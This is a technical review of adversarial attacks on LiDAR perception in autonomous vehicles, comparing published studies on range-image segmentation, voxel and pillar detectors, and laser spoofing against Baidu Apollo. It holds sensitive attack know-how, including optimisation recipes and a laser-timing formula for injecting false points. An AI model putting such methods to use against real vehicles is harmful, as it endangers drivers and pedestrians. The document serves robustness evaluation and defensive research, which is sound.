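Details that Gkillas and colleagues published with LiDAR-SHIELD may explain why the two papers' scores match even though their definitions of the attack budget conflict. The software runs the tested network as a separate service, which returns predictions or gradients on request. For segmentation it runs PGD for 40 steps, each of size ε/40. When ε limits the Euclidean norm over the whole image, these steps can change the image by at most ε in total, so no single pixel can change by more than ε. If the 2025 experiments used the same settings, their per-pixel limit never took effect,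 and both definitions describe the same attack.

LiDAR-SHIELD's results under the maximum norm, which limits the change to each pixel, also suggest that the budget of 3 is measured differently. On SemanticKITTI, LENet scored 43.9 mIoU (on a scale of 0 to 100) under attack with a per-pixel limit of 0.1, and 50.1 with the budget of 3. If the 3 were also a per-pixel limit in the same units, an attack with thirty times the budget would have done less damage.

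The unit of the budgets is uncertain. Range-view networks usually rescale their input, and the standard RangeNet++ settings for a 64-beam sensor subtract 12.12 metres from each range and divide by 12.32. Gkillas and colleagues describe the attack as acting on the network's input array, which suggests rescaled units. The table converts each budget both ways for a 64 by 1024 image. For the Euclidean norm, it assumes that the change is spread evenly over the pixels.

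| Norm and ε | Change per pixel, if in metres | Change per pixel, if rescaled | SemanticKITTI mIoU | SemanticPOSS mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 64.7 | 52.7 |
| Euclidean, 3 | 1.2 cm | 14 cm | 50.1 | 39.8 |
| Euclidean, 6 | 2.3 cm | 29 cm | 46.9 | 36.5 |
| Euclidean, 9 | 3.5 cm | 43 cm | 41.7 | 34.4 |
| Maximum, 0.1 | 10 cm | 1.2 m | 43.9 | 35.5 |
| Maximum, 0.3 | 30 cm | 3.7 m | 38.3 | 29.1 |
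| Maximum, 0.5 | 50 cm | 6.2 m | 34.7 | 28.8 |

The published figures could mean that a network loses a quarter of its score when surfaces shift by one centimetre, which would make it extremely fragile. They could also mean that a network loses 40 per cent when an attacker may move every surface by 3.7 metres, which would not make it extremely fragile, and some of those edits would change what the scene contains. The figures are therefore useful for comparing networks under one setting, but not for deciding how much sensor error a network can tolerate.

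The formulas also treat the image as having a single value per pixel. If an attack changes the range but not x, y and z, software could detect the edit by checking whether the range still equals √(x² + y² + z²). To avoid this, a careful attacker would change all four values together. The formulas also don't exclude empty pixels, where adding 0.3 to a placeholder has no physical meaning.

Changing the network made little difference. With the Euclidean budget of 6 on SemanticKITTI, LENet fell from 64.7 to 46.9, CENet from 61.7 to 44.3 and FIDNet from 60.8 to 44.1, losses of 27 or 28 per cent. The sample is narrow, though, because Jiao and colleagues based LENet on FIDNet.

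### A random search that beat PGD

LiDAR-SHIELD's most surprising result comes from *Square Attack*, which uses no gradients. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed it for photographs. The attacker submits an altered image, receives the network's scores, and keeps the alteration if the scores get worse.

The search begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each randomly raising or lowering its pixels by the full ε, because convolutional networks are especially sensitive to this pattern. The attack then picks a square at a random position, sets the perturbation of all its pixels to either +ε or −ε, and queries the network again. The squares shrink as the search goes on. On a range image, this moves whole patches of the scene nearer or farther, with a jump of 2ε wherever patches of opposite sign meet.

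LiDAR-SHIELD allows 1,000 queries and starts with squares that cover 40 per cent of the image. On a 64 by 1024 grid, such a square would be 162 pixels on each side, which is taller than the image, so the software must crop it somehow. If the squares shrink on the original schedule, scaled down to 1,000 queries, they end at about 10 pixels on each side. At 20 metres, a square of that size covers a patch 1.2 metres wide and 1.5 metres high.

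With a maximum-norm limit of 0.3, Square Attack reduced LENet's score on SemanticKITTI to 19.5 mIoU, while PGD reduced it to 38.3. Even with a limit of 0.5, PGD reduced it only to 34.7. PGD therefore does not give the upper bound on risk that Gkillas and colleagues expect from a white-box attack. An attacker who has the gradients can also run Square Attack, so the worst case at a limit of 0.3 is a score of 19.5 or lower.

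The most likely explanation is the step size. Forty steps of ε/40 add up to exactly ε, so a pixel reaches its limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With ε at 0.3, each step is 0.0075, and a pixel whose gradient is positive for 30 steps and negative for 10 finishes at 0.15, half the budget. Square Attack sets every pixel to its limit before the first query. PGD users normally choose larger steps and use projection to keep the changes within the budget.

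Andriushchenko and colleagues point to another possible cause. Some networks have gradients that give poor directions for an attack, so they look robust until someone uses a gradient-free method. In their tests on photographs, Square Attack sometimes beat white-box attacks. LENet has no defence designed to hide its gradients, so this cause seems less likely here. Rerunning PGD with steps four times as large, from several random starting points, would probably show whether poor gradients are responsible.

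Until someone does, LiDAR-SHIELD's PGD scores are best treated as the result of a weak attack. A network or cleaning step that withstands this version of PGD has therefore passed an easier test than the ε values suggest.

### Generating whole scenes

*Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* generates range images from random noise instead of altering an existing scan. It uses a diffusion model, which gradually removes the noise until a plausible image remains. The model works on a compressed version of the range image, called a latent, and takes 50 steps. It also receives a map of the class that belongs in each pixel, so the correct labels are fixed before the scene is generated.

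For the first half of the process, the model runs normally and settles the layout of the scene. After that, each step has an extra stage. The software decodes the latent z into a range image, passes it to a segmentation network, and computes the gradient g of that network's error with respect to z. It then adds

$$z\leftarrow z+s\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2}$$

where s sets the strength of the attack. The delay is needed because the segmentation network has never been trained on half-finished images and gives unreliable gradients for them. The process has no other randomness after the starting noise, so running it again with s = 0 gives an unattacked twin of the same scene.

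The experiment generated 1,024 scenes at each strength, using CENet for the gradients. RangeNet++, which contributed no gradients, then labelled the same scenes to test whether the attack transfers. For comparison, two fixed-budget attacks were applied to finished clean scenes. FGSM takes a single step of size ε, and SegPGD is a version of PGD adapted to segmentation. The Fréchet range image distance (FRID) measures realism by comparing the internal features that a segmentation network computes for generated and real scans. A lower FRID indicates greater realism.

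| Attack | CENet mIoU lost (white-box) | RangeNet++ mIoU lost (transfer) | FRID |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 106.9 |
| Guided diffusion, s = 3 | 25.7% | 18.7% | 98.6 |
| Guided diffusion, s = 6 | 46.8% | 40.1% | 108.6 |
| Guided diffusion, s = 10 | 64.2% | 58.4% | 136.1 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.016 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 109.8 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.063 | 61.3% | 65.7% | 135.5 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.120 | 63.2% | 77.5% | 207.5 |
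| SegPGD, ε = 0.004 | 53.3% | 21.7% | 106.9 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.016 | 91.6% | 60.0% | 107.8 |
| SegPGD, ε = 0.120 | 98.0% | 69.9% | 133.4 |

The paper emphasises the comparison between s = 6 and SegPGD at 0.004, where the diffusion attack transfers almost twice as well at similar realism. But SegPGD at 0.016 beats the strongest diffusion setting on all three measures, and even single-step FGSM at 0.016 does more damage to both networks than s = 6, with nearly the same FRID. (SegPGD also took 20 steps of 0.01 each, many times its budget of 0.016, which fits the suspicion that LiDAR-SHIELD's PGD was held back by short steps.)

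The percentage losses are also measured from very low scores. On the clean generated scenes, CENet scored 9.19 mIoU and RangeNet++ 18.91, whereas CENet scored 61.7 on real scans in LiDAR-SHIELD. A 46.8 per cent loss from 9.19 is 4.3 points. The paper reports relative losses to separate the effect of the attack from the quality of the generator, but if a network already mislabels most classes, its accuracy on them cannot fall much further.

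The scores for common classes are more informative. CENet's IoU for cars fell from 42.1 on the clean scenes to 5.8 at s = 6. RangeNet++'s fell from 68.5 to 31.3 at s = 6 and 16.6 at s = 10. SegPGD at 0.016 wiped out CENet's car labels but left RangeNet++ at 58.0. The diffusion attack therefore transfers much better for cars, which is the best evidence in its favour.

The apparent transfer could have another explanation. The attack counts a label as wrong when it differs from the map the model started with. If the guidance distorts a car until it no longer has the shape of a car, a network that labels it as something else may be right, and other networks will tend to agree, which would look exactly like good transfer. The guided scenes differ from their clean counterparts by as much as 2.00 at a single pixel, which appears to be the full width of the scale, so changes of this kind are possible.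 FRID wouldn't reveal them because it measures whether the scenes resemble real scans in general, not whether each one matches its map. People could check for them by inspecting a few hundred scenes by hand.

In further runs, starting the guidance a quarter of the way through, at s = 6, raised the transfer loss from 40.1 to 51.2 per cent but worsened FRID from 108.6 to 123.2. The attack can also target a particular misclassification. In one example, it changed the label from road to sidewalk for 35.8 per cent of the pixels that CENet had labelled road, while 51.1 per cent stayed road.

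To attack a moving car this way, an attacker would have to replace entire scans with scenes unrelated to the actual street. The method makes more sense as a way to generate difficult test cases, provided that the labels are correct.

### From edited files to vehicles and detectors

All these attacks need time to process a finished scan, but a spinning LiDAR typically produces a new one every tenth of a second. At LENet's published speed, 1,000 queries take about 38 seconds, and the forward passes alone for 40 PGD steps take 1.5 seconds. An attacker inside the vehicle's computer would therefore have to prepare in advance one change that works on many scans, which the gradient experiments don't test. The attacks also use the true labels, although an attacker could use the network's predictions on the clean scan instead.

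Gkillas and colleagues also ran their 2025 attack on data from a demonstration vehicle with a 16-beam LiDAR, collected over 20 minutes of city driving. The scans had no human labels, so they compared LENet's output under attack with its output on the clean data, which makes the clean score 1 by definition. The attack lowered the score to 0.437 at ε = 1 and 0.325 at ε = 3. Gkillas and colleagues expected LENet to be more vulnerable here because it had been trained on data from a different sensor. The experiment added a realistic scene and computer, but the attack still edited the data directly, without using a laser or physical object.

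The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. Gkillas and Lalos co-authored the 2025 paper, the LiDAR-SHIELD paper and the diffusion study, so an independent replication with stated units would be more useful than testing another network under the same settings.

No one appears to have published a gradient attack on the range image of a 3D detector such as LaserNet or RangeDet. *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, reports attacks on detectors using point clouds from the Waymo and nuScenes driving datasets. A range-image attack is technically feasible. Fan and colleagues define a pixel's neighbours in RangeDet as the 3 by 3 block around it, so changing a distance never changes which pixels the network combines, and the gradients stay usable. Adapting PGD would only require replacing the segmentation loss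 with a hiding loss. LiDAR-SHIELD already includes most of the components, but it applies its range-image attacks only to segmentation networks and gives its detectors, SECOND and PointPillars, altered point clouds.

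## Experiments that move, delete or add points before voxel and pillar detectors

Digital attacks on 3D detectors usually move, delete or add points before the software sorts the point cloud into voxels or pillars. In *A Comprehensive Study of the Robustness for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detectors*, Zhang, Hou and Yuan adapted these attacks to road scenes and tested them on eight detectors. When they moved points, the pillar detector did far worse than the voxel detectors. Chandorkar, Krink and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Comprehensive Robustness Analysis of LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), using different attacks and mostly different detectors.

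### Three ways to edit the points

Let p_1 to p_N be the points of the scan, G the true boxes and L_det the detector's loss. An attack that moves points looks for the shifts δ that solve

$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_N} L_{det}(\{p_i+\delta_i\},G)\qquad\text{subject to } \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2\le\varepsilon \text{ for every point}$$

Here ε is a plain distance in centimetres. Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, give the projection step as

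$$\delta_i\leftarrow\varepsilon\,\frac{\delta_i}{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2}\qquad\text{if } \lVert\delta_i\rVert_2>\varepsilon$$

This shortens the shift without changing its direction. Zhang, Hou and Yuan use 40 steps of ε/30, so if every step has its full length, a point can reach its limit even when five of the steps go backwards. These steps are somewhat longer than the ε/40 steps that probably weakened PGD on range images.

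To choose points for deletion, the attacker scores each one by the size of its gradient:

$$s_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial L_{det}}{\partial p_i}\right\rVert_2$$

Each point's score measures how much the loss would change if the point moved slightly, and the attack uses it to estimate the effect of deleting the point. The attack deletes the points with the highest scores, recomputes the scores for the rest, and repeats. Removing 2 per cent of a 100,000-point scan in ten rounds means deleting 200 points per round.

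An attack that adds points copies those with the highest scores, then moves only the copies in whatever direction raises the loss. To keep the result close to the original, it penalises the Chamfer distance, which is the average distance from each point in one scan to the nearest point in the other, measured in both directions. This penalty has little effect on a small number of additions. If 164 copies each end up 30 centimetres from the nearest original point, the Chamfer distance of a 100,000-point scan rises by only half a millimetre.

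### What voxels do to a moved point

SECOND, the voxel detector that appears most often in these experiments, describes each voxel V by the average of its N_V points:

$$f_V=\frac{1}{N_V}\sum_{p_i\in V}p_i$$

Suppose a cell runs from 20.00 to 20.05 metres along one axis and holds points at 20.01, 20.02 and 20.04. If the attacker moves the point at 20.01 forward by 3 centimetres, it stays in the cell and the average rises by 1 centimetre. If the attacker instead moves the point at 20.04 the same distance, it lands at 20.07, in the next cell, which was empty. The old cell's average falls from 20.023 to 20.015. SECOND processes only occupied cells, so it now also processes the next cell.

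Averaging also restricts the attacker. Each point's gradient is the voxel's gradient divided by N_V, so the attack shifts all the points in a voxel equally. In a deletion attack, dividing by N_V favours points in voxels with few points, where removing one may empty the voxel.

Zhang, Hou and Yuan measured the effect of cell boundaries on SECOND, whose cells are 5 centimetres wide. When they moved points by up to 7 centimetres but left them assigned to their original cells, SECOND kept 99.2 per cent of its mAP. When they reassigned the moved points to cells, as a real system would, the score rose to 103.2 per cent, slightly better than without the attack. They then reversed every shift, and the score fell to 85.7 per cent. With a limit of 10 centimetres, SECOND kept 93.8 per cent after reassignment and 70.8 per cent with reversed shifts.

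Zhang, Hou and Yuan suggest that re-sorting breaks up the pattern the attack creates. This could explain why the gradient stops working, but not why it points the wrong way. Cell boundaries seem to be responsible, because with 20-centimetre cells the ordinary shifts did more damage than the reversed ones. For voxel detectors, the rest of the study used re-sorting and reversed shifts. This is a workaround, so the resulting scores may be well above the true worst case.

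Random movement does much less harm than movement in a consistent direction. In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) tested six detectors, including SECOND and PointPillars, on a series of increasingly harmful changes that need no gradients. All six withstood random shifts of randomly chosen points, but none was robust when randomly chosen points moved towards the centre. None was robust to the later levels either, which moved outer points inwards and then added or deleted points.

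### Eight detectors under the same attacks

The table shows what share of its original mAP each detector kept on KITTI in Zhang, Hou and Yuan's study. The attacks moved points by up to 10 centimetres, deleted 2 per cent of them, or added 164 points that could each be moved up to 30 centimetres.

| Detector | Input | Points moved | Points deleted | Points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECOND | voxels | 70.8% | 67.9% | 85.5% |
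| Voxel R-CNN | voxels | 80.2% | 64.8% | 91.5% |
| Part-A² | voxels | 75.1% | 64.5% | 92.6% |
| PDV | voxels | 61.6% | 48.1% | 64.1% |
| PV-RCNN | voxels and points | 49.8% | 63.2% | 90.6% |
| PointPillars | pillars | 7.3% | 65.1% | 89.8% |
| 3DSSD | points | 19.1% | 57.8% | 68.3% |
| PointRCNN | points | 14.4% | 68.5% | 72.9% |

(The paper's text gives 72.82 per cent for PointPillars under moved points. Its mAP fell from 67.22 to 4.89, so this is a misprint for 7.28.)

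The detectors differ far more in their robustness to moved points than to deleted ones. PDV is unusually sensitive to both deletions and additions, probably because it uses the number of points in a candidate box to estimate confidence.

PointPillars is vulnerable to moved points largely because of how it describes them. Besides a point's coordinates and intensity, it uses the point's offsets from the pillar's centre and from the average position of the pillar's points. A version without the offsets kept 64.3 per cent of its mAP under the 10-centimetre attack, while changing the pillars' width made little difference. The offsets are probably more sensitive than the coordinates because they are much smaller. In a pillar 16 centimetres wide, no point is more than 8 centimetres from the centre along either horizontal axis. A 5-centimetre shift is large compared with that offset, but it changes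 a coordinate of 20 metres by only a quarter of one per cent.

The ranking reverses when the attacker has no access to the target detector. Shifts computed on PointRCNN left SECOND with 49.8 per cent of its mAP and PointPillars with 81.3 per cent. Shifts computed on PointNet++, a segmentation network, left them with 48.1 and 80.2 per cent. SECOND did worse under these transferred attacks than under the white-box attack, so its white-box score of 70.8 per cent overstates its robustness. PointPillars is extremely fragile when the attacker has its gradients, but much less so when the attacker has to use another network's. Zhang, Hou and Yuan warn against concluding from the white-box scores that voxel detectors are inherently robust.

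### LiDAR-SHIELD's results

Gkillas and colleagues ran the three attacks on SECOND and PointPillars for LiDAR-SHIELD, using KITTI and scans from the driving simulator CARLA. These are the shares of mAP that each detector kept:

| Attack | SECOND, KITTI | PointPillars, KITTI | SECOND, CARLA | PointPillars, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points moved up to 5 cm | 90.9% | 33.0% | 89.1% | 22.8% |
| Points moved up to 10 cm | 65.5% | 10.6% | 73.2% | 3.5% |
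| 1.5% of points deleted | 68.0% | 57.4% | 85.3% | 80.0% |
| 300 points added, moved up to 50 cm | 65.3% | 75.8% | 78.5% | 93.9% |

Gkillas and colleagues conclude that voxel detectors may be less sensitive to moved points than pillar detectors. Their experiment is closer to a replication than to independent evidence, because it uses the same number and size of steps as the earlier study. They don't mention reversing the shifts, but SECOND's score of 65.5 per cent is much closer to the earlier score with reversal than to the one without. When points were added, PointPillars did better than SECOND on both datasets.

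A larger budget sometimes made added points less harmful. When the added points could travel 70 centimetres instead of 50, SECOND's score on KITTI recovered to 71.1 per cent. Gkillas and colleagues think the points moved too far from the places that influence the detector most.

### LiDAttack, a search without gradients

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *LiDAttack*, add between 5 and 40 points within 20 centimetres of an object to hide it or change its label. Their genetic algorithm keeps 20 candidate arrangements, combines the best ones and makes random changes. It also uses simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck. While the detector still recognises the object with confidence S, an arrangement's fitness is 1 − S. Once the object disappears, the fitness becomes

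$$f=(1-S)+\frac{\alpha}{1+d_1}+\frac{\beta}{1+d_2}$$

where d_1 is the distance from the added points to the object, d_2 is the distance between the added points, and α and β are weights. The extra terms favour a compact cluster close to the target, which is easier to make as a solid object. A simulated LiDAR scans the corresponding shape before each query, so the search takes account of how a sensor would sample it.

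An attack succeeds if confidence in the correct label falls below the detector's default threshold, or if a wrong label scores above it. On KITTI's easy cars, attacks using 10 points succeeded 82 per cent of the time against PointPillars but only 55 per cent against PV-RCNN++. With 40 points, the rates were 99 and 80 per cent. Chen and colleagues also printed an object that fits in a 20-centimetre cube and placed it beside a bicycle. Viewed straight on from 6.3 to 7.3 metres away, the object fooled the detectors more than 85 per cent of the time. In simulation, success dropped sharply once the object turned by more than 10 degrees.

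Other researchers got weaker results. The version of the attack in LiDAR-SHIELD added 20 points within half a metre of each target and reduced SECOND's mAP on KITTI from 70.4 to 52.5. It allowed 1,000 queries per object, while Chen and colleagues' settings of 20 arrangements and 1,000 generations imply about 20,000, not counting the annealing. Chandorkar and colleagues found almost no effect, with AP typically falling by less than 2.6 per cent.

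The results differ most for PointPillars on nuScenes. Chen and colleagues' attack succeeded on 86 per cent of easy cars with 10 points, whereas Chandorkar and colleagues measured no loss of AP on cars. Average confidence didn't fall either, which AP alone can't show because it depends on how detections rank against each other. The budgets or implementations probably differed, or the attack affected only a small share of the objects in the average. Chandorkar and colleagues' conclusion that detectors are robust to black-box attacks is too broad, since point shifts transferred from PointRCNN halved SECOND's mAP.

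### Are voxels or pillars more fragile?

Chandorkar and colleagues tested two voxel detectors, CenterPoint and the newer FocalFormer3D, and two pillar detectors, PointPillars and the newer PillarNeSt. They moved, deleted and added points using IoU-S, an attack that lowers a confidence score combining the predicted class probability with the predicted quality of the box. The table gives the percentage of AP that each detector lost on cars.

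| Detector | Input | Moved, nuScenes | Deleted, nuScenes | Added, nuScenes | Moved, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | voxels | 65.5% | 15.1% | 3.9% | 91.0% |
| FocalFormer3D | voxels | 38.9% | 20.6% | 7.8% | 88.5% |
| PillarNeSt | pillars | 20.2% | 24.6% | 32.2% | 18.6% |
| PointPillars | pillars | 10.0% | 25.9% | 85.4% | 9.4% |

The results for PointPillars here are almost the reverse of those on KITTI. It lost about 10 per cent of its AP when the attack moved points, compared with 89 to 93 per cent under the 10-centimetre attacks on KITTI. When the attack added points, it lost 85 per cent, compared with 10 to 24 per cent on KITTI.

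Different datasets can't fully explain this, because Zhang, Hou and Yuan also tested Waymo and found a similar ranking to KITTI's. The choice of metric can't fully explain it either, because KITTI and Waymo both require a large overlap between the predicted and true boxes, yet PointPillars collapsed on one and lost only 9.4 per cent on the other. The metric may help explain why the voxel detectors lost more on Waymo than on nuScenes, which matches boxes by centre distance with the same lenient limits as Argoverse 2. It also complicates a dispute about point density. Zhang, Hou and Yuan attribute better robustness on Waymo to its denser scans, while Chandorkar and colleagues argue that density doesn't protect detectors.

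PointPillars is the only detector in both studies, so differences between models account for some of the disagreement about voxels but none about PointPillars. In the newer study, CenterPoint and PillarNeSt both predict objects from their centres, yet CenterPoint lost three times as much when points moved, so the way they predict boxes is unlikely to explain the gap. However, the two detectors also have different backbones, the layers that extract features from the grid.

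Chandorkar and colleagues chose their attacks so that at least one favoured each detector. They expected moving points to be especially effective against voxel detectors and adding points to be especially effective against pillar detectors, and the results largely confirm this. Their comparison doesn't relate the losses to a displacement in centimetres, so it can't show which type of detector better tolerates a given sensor error.

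The borrowed attacks in the earlier study also hurt the voxel detector more than PointPillars, which kept about 80 per cent of its mAP. Like them, IoU-S may have failed to exploit the pillar offsets that make PointPillars so vulnerable to PGD, which could explain the difference between the studies. Running PGD and IoU-S on SECOND, CenterPoint and both pillar detectors, with the same limit in centimetres, would test this. For now, the two studies report conflicting results for PointPillars when points are moved, and neither establishes a general ranking of voxel and pillar detectors.

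AP also doesn't measure all of the damage. When Chandorkar and colleagues deleted points, FocalFormer3D still detected many objects but got their headings badly wrong. A planner could then misjudge which way a car was about to move.

### Changing the features inside a voxel detector

In *ConvNet-Generated Adversarial Perturbations for Evaluating 3D Object Detection Robustness*, Abraha, Graham-Knight and colleagues (2025) train a small network to generate the perturbations. The network alters each voxel's averaged features after the software has assigned the points to voxels, leaving the raw points and the range image unchanged. Training requires the detector's gradients, but the trained network takes only 1.2 to 2 milliseconds per scan.

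SECOND lost 8.3 per cent of its mAP on KITTI, and CenterPoint lost 23.9 per cent on nuScenes. For objects 10 to 30 metres away, the changes to point positions averaged roughly 1 to 3 centimetres on KITTI and about half that on nuScenes. On KITTI, AP fell by about 13 per cent for pedestrians and 14 per cent for cyclists, but only 0.2 per cent for cars. An overall average can therefore greatly understate the danger to people outside vehicles.

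These changes may not correspond to any possible scan. The average of the points in a cell must lie inside that cell, but on KITTI the network can shift it by up to 20 centimetres, which could put it well outside a 5-centimetre voxel. The attacker would also need to insert code into the detector. Abraha and colleagues propose the method mainly for monitoring robustness, which suits it better than attacking does.

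### What an attacker on the road could use

The 10-centimetre shifts, like edits to every pixel of a range image, are mainly a threat when an attacker has compromised the software. Deleting points is more physically plausible, but the tests removed high-scoring points scattered through the scan, whereas a laser suppresses returns in one sector. Adding points is closest to laser spoofing. Zhang, Hou and Yuan's attack added 164 points, which is within the number Sun and colleagues could inject, but it may spread them over the whole scene and place them off the laser rays.

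Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generating 3D Adversarial Point Clouds under the Principle of LiDARs*, impose these physical limits in simulation. Their attacker adds up to about 100 points within 10 degrees, fixing each point's direction to a real laser ray and optimising only its distance. To hide an object, the attacker places the points above it, where the object doesn't block them. This hid 95 per cent of the targets from PointPillars and 50 per cent from SECOND. Placing points on the road 10 metres ahead created a false object in 31 per cent of attempts against PointPillars and 72 per cent against SECOND.

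Which detector is more vulnerable therefore depends on the attacker's goal, even with the same limits on the added points. Yang and colleagues suggest that PointPillars is easier to make miss a car because points added above the car share its pillars and can disrupt its features, whereas in SECOND they usually fall into separate voxels. The success rates are for a white-box attacker who has the current scan and can place every false point accurately.

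An attacker may also be able to move many points without touching the LiDAR data. A car travels while its sensor turns, so software uses the car's estimated trajectory to line up points measured at different moments. *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation* shows that small errors introduced into this trajectory can hide objects or put them in the wrong place. The attacker alters the trajectory and can't shift each point separately, so losses under point-by-point PGD don't predict how well such an attack would work.

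## Fake vehicles inserted into recorded scans

A real car just ahead of the sensor returns far more points than an early spoofing laser could add. Researchers added a few dozen false points to scans recorded on the road to test whether detectors would still detect the points as a car.

### Replaying false points

In *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*, Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues (2015) replayed and spoofed LiDAR pulses in the laboratory with cheap commodity hardware. Their false points could appear only farther from the LiDAR than the spoofing device. In *Illusion and Dazzle*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) also made points appear nearer than the device, but could produce at most 10, all in one horizontal line.

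Cao and colleagues rebuilt Shin's device with a faster laser and a lens. They attacked a Velodyne VLP-16, which has 16 lasers, fires one of them every 2.304 microseconds, and starts a new column every 55.296 microseconds. A photodiode detects one of the sensor's pulses and triggers the attack laser after a chosen delay. If the device stands D metres from the sensor, a false point at r metres on the nth firing after the detected one, in the same column, needs a delay of

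$$\tau=n\times 2.304\ \mu\text{s}+\frac{2(r-D)}{c}$$

To place a false point 5 metres from the LiDAR sensor on its next firing, an attacker 10 metres away must wait 2.271 microseconds after detecting a laser pulse before sending one back. Waiting another 55.296 microseconds moves the point one column sideways. Cao and colleagues produced about 100 points this way, 60 of them reliably.

They then added false points to scans that Baidu had recorded in Sunnyvale, California, and ran the scans through the perception software of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system. They replayed Shin's points and their own, and also tried their own at 100 angles around the car. They then generated 100 random shapes 4 to 6 metres away, each with 160 points, which was more than their laser could produce. Apollo reported no false obstacle in any of these tests. *Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023), a paper on defending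 detectors, describes Shin's method as sufficient to forge a car, which seems to conflict with these results.

### Optimising the points against Apollo

Apollo sorts the points into a bird's-eye grid of 512 by 512 cells and describes each cell by eight numbers, including its point count and the mean and maximum height of its points. For each cell, the network predicts an "objectness" (the probability that the cell belongs to an obstacle) and a "positiveness" (its confidence in the detection). Apollo groups cells whose objectness exceeds 0.5, then keeps only groups whose average positiveness exceeds 0.1.

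Cao and colleagues designed an attack, Adv-LiDAR, to raise both values at a chosen spot. It starts from a pattern of points that their laser had actually produced. The attack rotates the pattern by θ, shifts it by τ and multiplies its heights by s, which gives the altered pattern T′. For a recorded scan X, it solves

$$\min_{\theta,\tau,s}\ \sum_{k} w_k\left(1-P_k(x')\,O_k(x')\right),\qquad x'=\Phi(X)\oplus\Phi(T')$$

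Here O_k and P_k are the objectness and positiveness of cell k, and the weight w_k is largest at the target position. The function Φ turns points into cell features, and ⊕ merges the two sets of features as Apollo would if it received all the points together. Suppose a cell has four road returns with a mean height of 0.1 metres and the attack adds two points at 1 metre. The merged cell has six points, with a mean height of 0.4 metres and a maximum height of 1 metre.

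Cao and colleagues moved the pattern's feature map and interpolated between neighbouring cells to keep the gradient usable when points crossed cell boundaries. The optimiser still got stuck because the loss was bumpy over short distances and nearly flat over long ones, so they started it from a grid of many rotations and shifts and kept the best result.

With 60 points, the attack created an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in about 75 per cent of scans. The average over attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points was 43.3 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent without the many starting points. The paper reports this as a 2.65-fold improvement, but the two averages give 2.3. The 300 test scans come from a 30-second recording at roughly ten scans a second, so they are probably every scan from one short drive. The 75 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on other streets.

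Ground returns helped create the fake obstacles. One successful attack added only 20 points, but Apollo reported an obstacle containing 283 because the software had grouped the false points with returns from the road. The bird's-eye grid makes this mistake easier because it keeps only a summary of the heights in each cell.

Patterns of 60 points that succeeded on one scan still succeeded more than 75 per cent of the time, on average, over the next 15 scans, or about 1.5 seconds of driving. In Apollo's planning simulator, one false obstacle made the software plan to bring a car from 43 km/h to a stop within a second, and another kept a car waiting after the light had turned green. The simulator moves the car exactly as planned, without modelling physics. Stopping that fast would take a deceleration of 12 metres per second squared, so the test is evidence only that the software planned to brake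 hard.

Adv-LiDAR needs access to Apollo's parameters. Sun and colleagues used it to make 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0, a later version, but none of them transferred to PointPillars or to PointRCNN, a detector that works on individual points.

### Why sixty points can pass for a car

Sun and colleagues wanted to know why Adv-LiDAR worked at all, given that a real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points. They noted that real cars sometimes return very few points, either because something stands in front of them or because they are far away. Distance alone can account for a count of 60. The number of returns falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a car that returns 2,000 points at 6 metres returns about

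$$2000\times\left(\frac{6}{35}\right)^2\approx 59$$

at 35 metres. A useful detector has to recognise such cars. Sun and colleagues suspected that detectors would also accept the same few points right in front of the vehicle, where a car could not produce so few.

One experiment used 100 KITTI scans, each containing a partly occluded car. It compared the confidence of three detectors, Apollo 5.0, PointPillars and PointRCNN, in each car before and after the car's points were moved to a clear spot 5 to 8 metres ahead. Whatever had been hiding the car stayed where it was. All three detectors found every moved car, and for 99.5 per cent of the cars the confidence changed by less than 10 per cent.

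They repeated the procedure with 100 cars more than 30 metres away. The detectors again found every moved car, and the confidence changed by less than 7.5 per cent for 99.5 per cent of them.

The moved cars break two physical rules. If only a corner of a nearby car returns points, another object must be blocking the rest. Sun and colleagues call this relation inter-occlusion, and a moved occluded car violates it because nothing stands in front of the car. A distant car moved closer violates intra-occlusion, the rule that an object's near surface stops laser beams from going farther. If a car fills 2,000 laser directions but returns only 60 points, the other 1,940 beams must have passed through it.

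Sun and colleagues attribute the hidden-car result to training, which teaches detectors to draw a complete box around a partly visible car. Convolutions combine information from nearby cells, but the object hiding the car may be several metres away in 3D, so the network learns to infer the box from the car's visible points alone. The two objects are adjacent in a range image, and Sun and colleagues later designed a detector called SVF to use this adjacency. They explain the distant-car result by noting that detectors are designed to ignore absolute position. PointRCNN, for example, measures points from the centre of each candidate box.

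The explanation fits the results well, although the experiments measured only the networks' outputs, not what they had learned. A retraining test gives it some further support. Sun and colleagues inserted two 60-point fakes into every KITTI training scan, in places where nothing could have hidden part of a car, and retrained the detectors. The attack's success rate fell only from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent on PointPillars and from 88.3 to 79.7 per cent on PointRCNN. Accuracy on KITTI's hard category, which includes heavily occluded cars, fell by more than 10 per cent. The detectors seem to have become less likely to detect any sparse car, real or fake, and not to have learned when sparseness indicates a fake.

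### An attack that needs no access to the detector

An attacker who knows about this weakness can copy the sparse points of a real car instead of optimising points against a particular network. Sun and colleagues took 100 point sets from occluded cars in KITTI, each with 5 to 200 points. They made another 100 by simulating LiDAR scans of a 3D car model in different poses, with different parts hidden.

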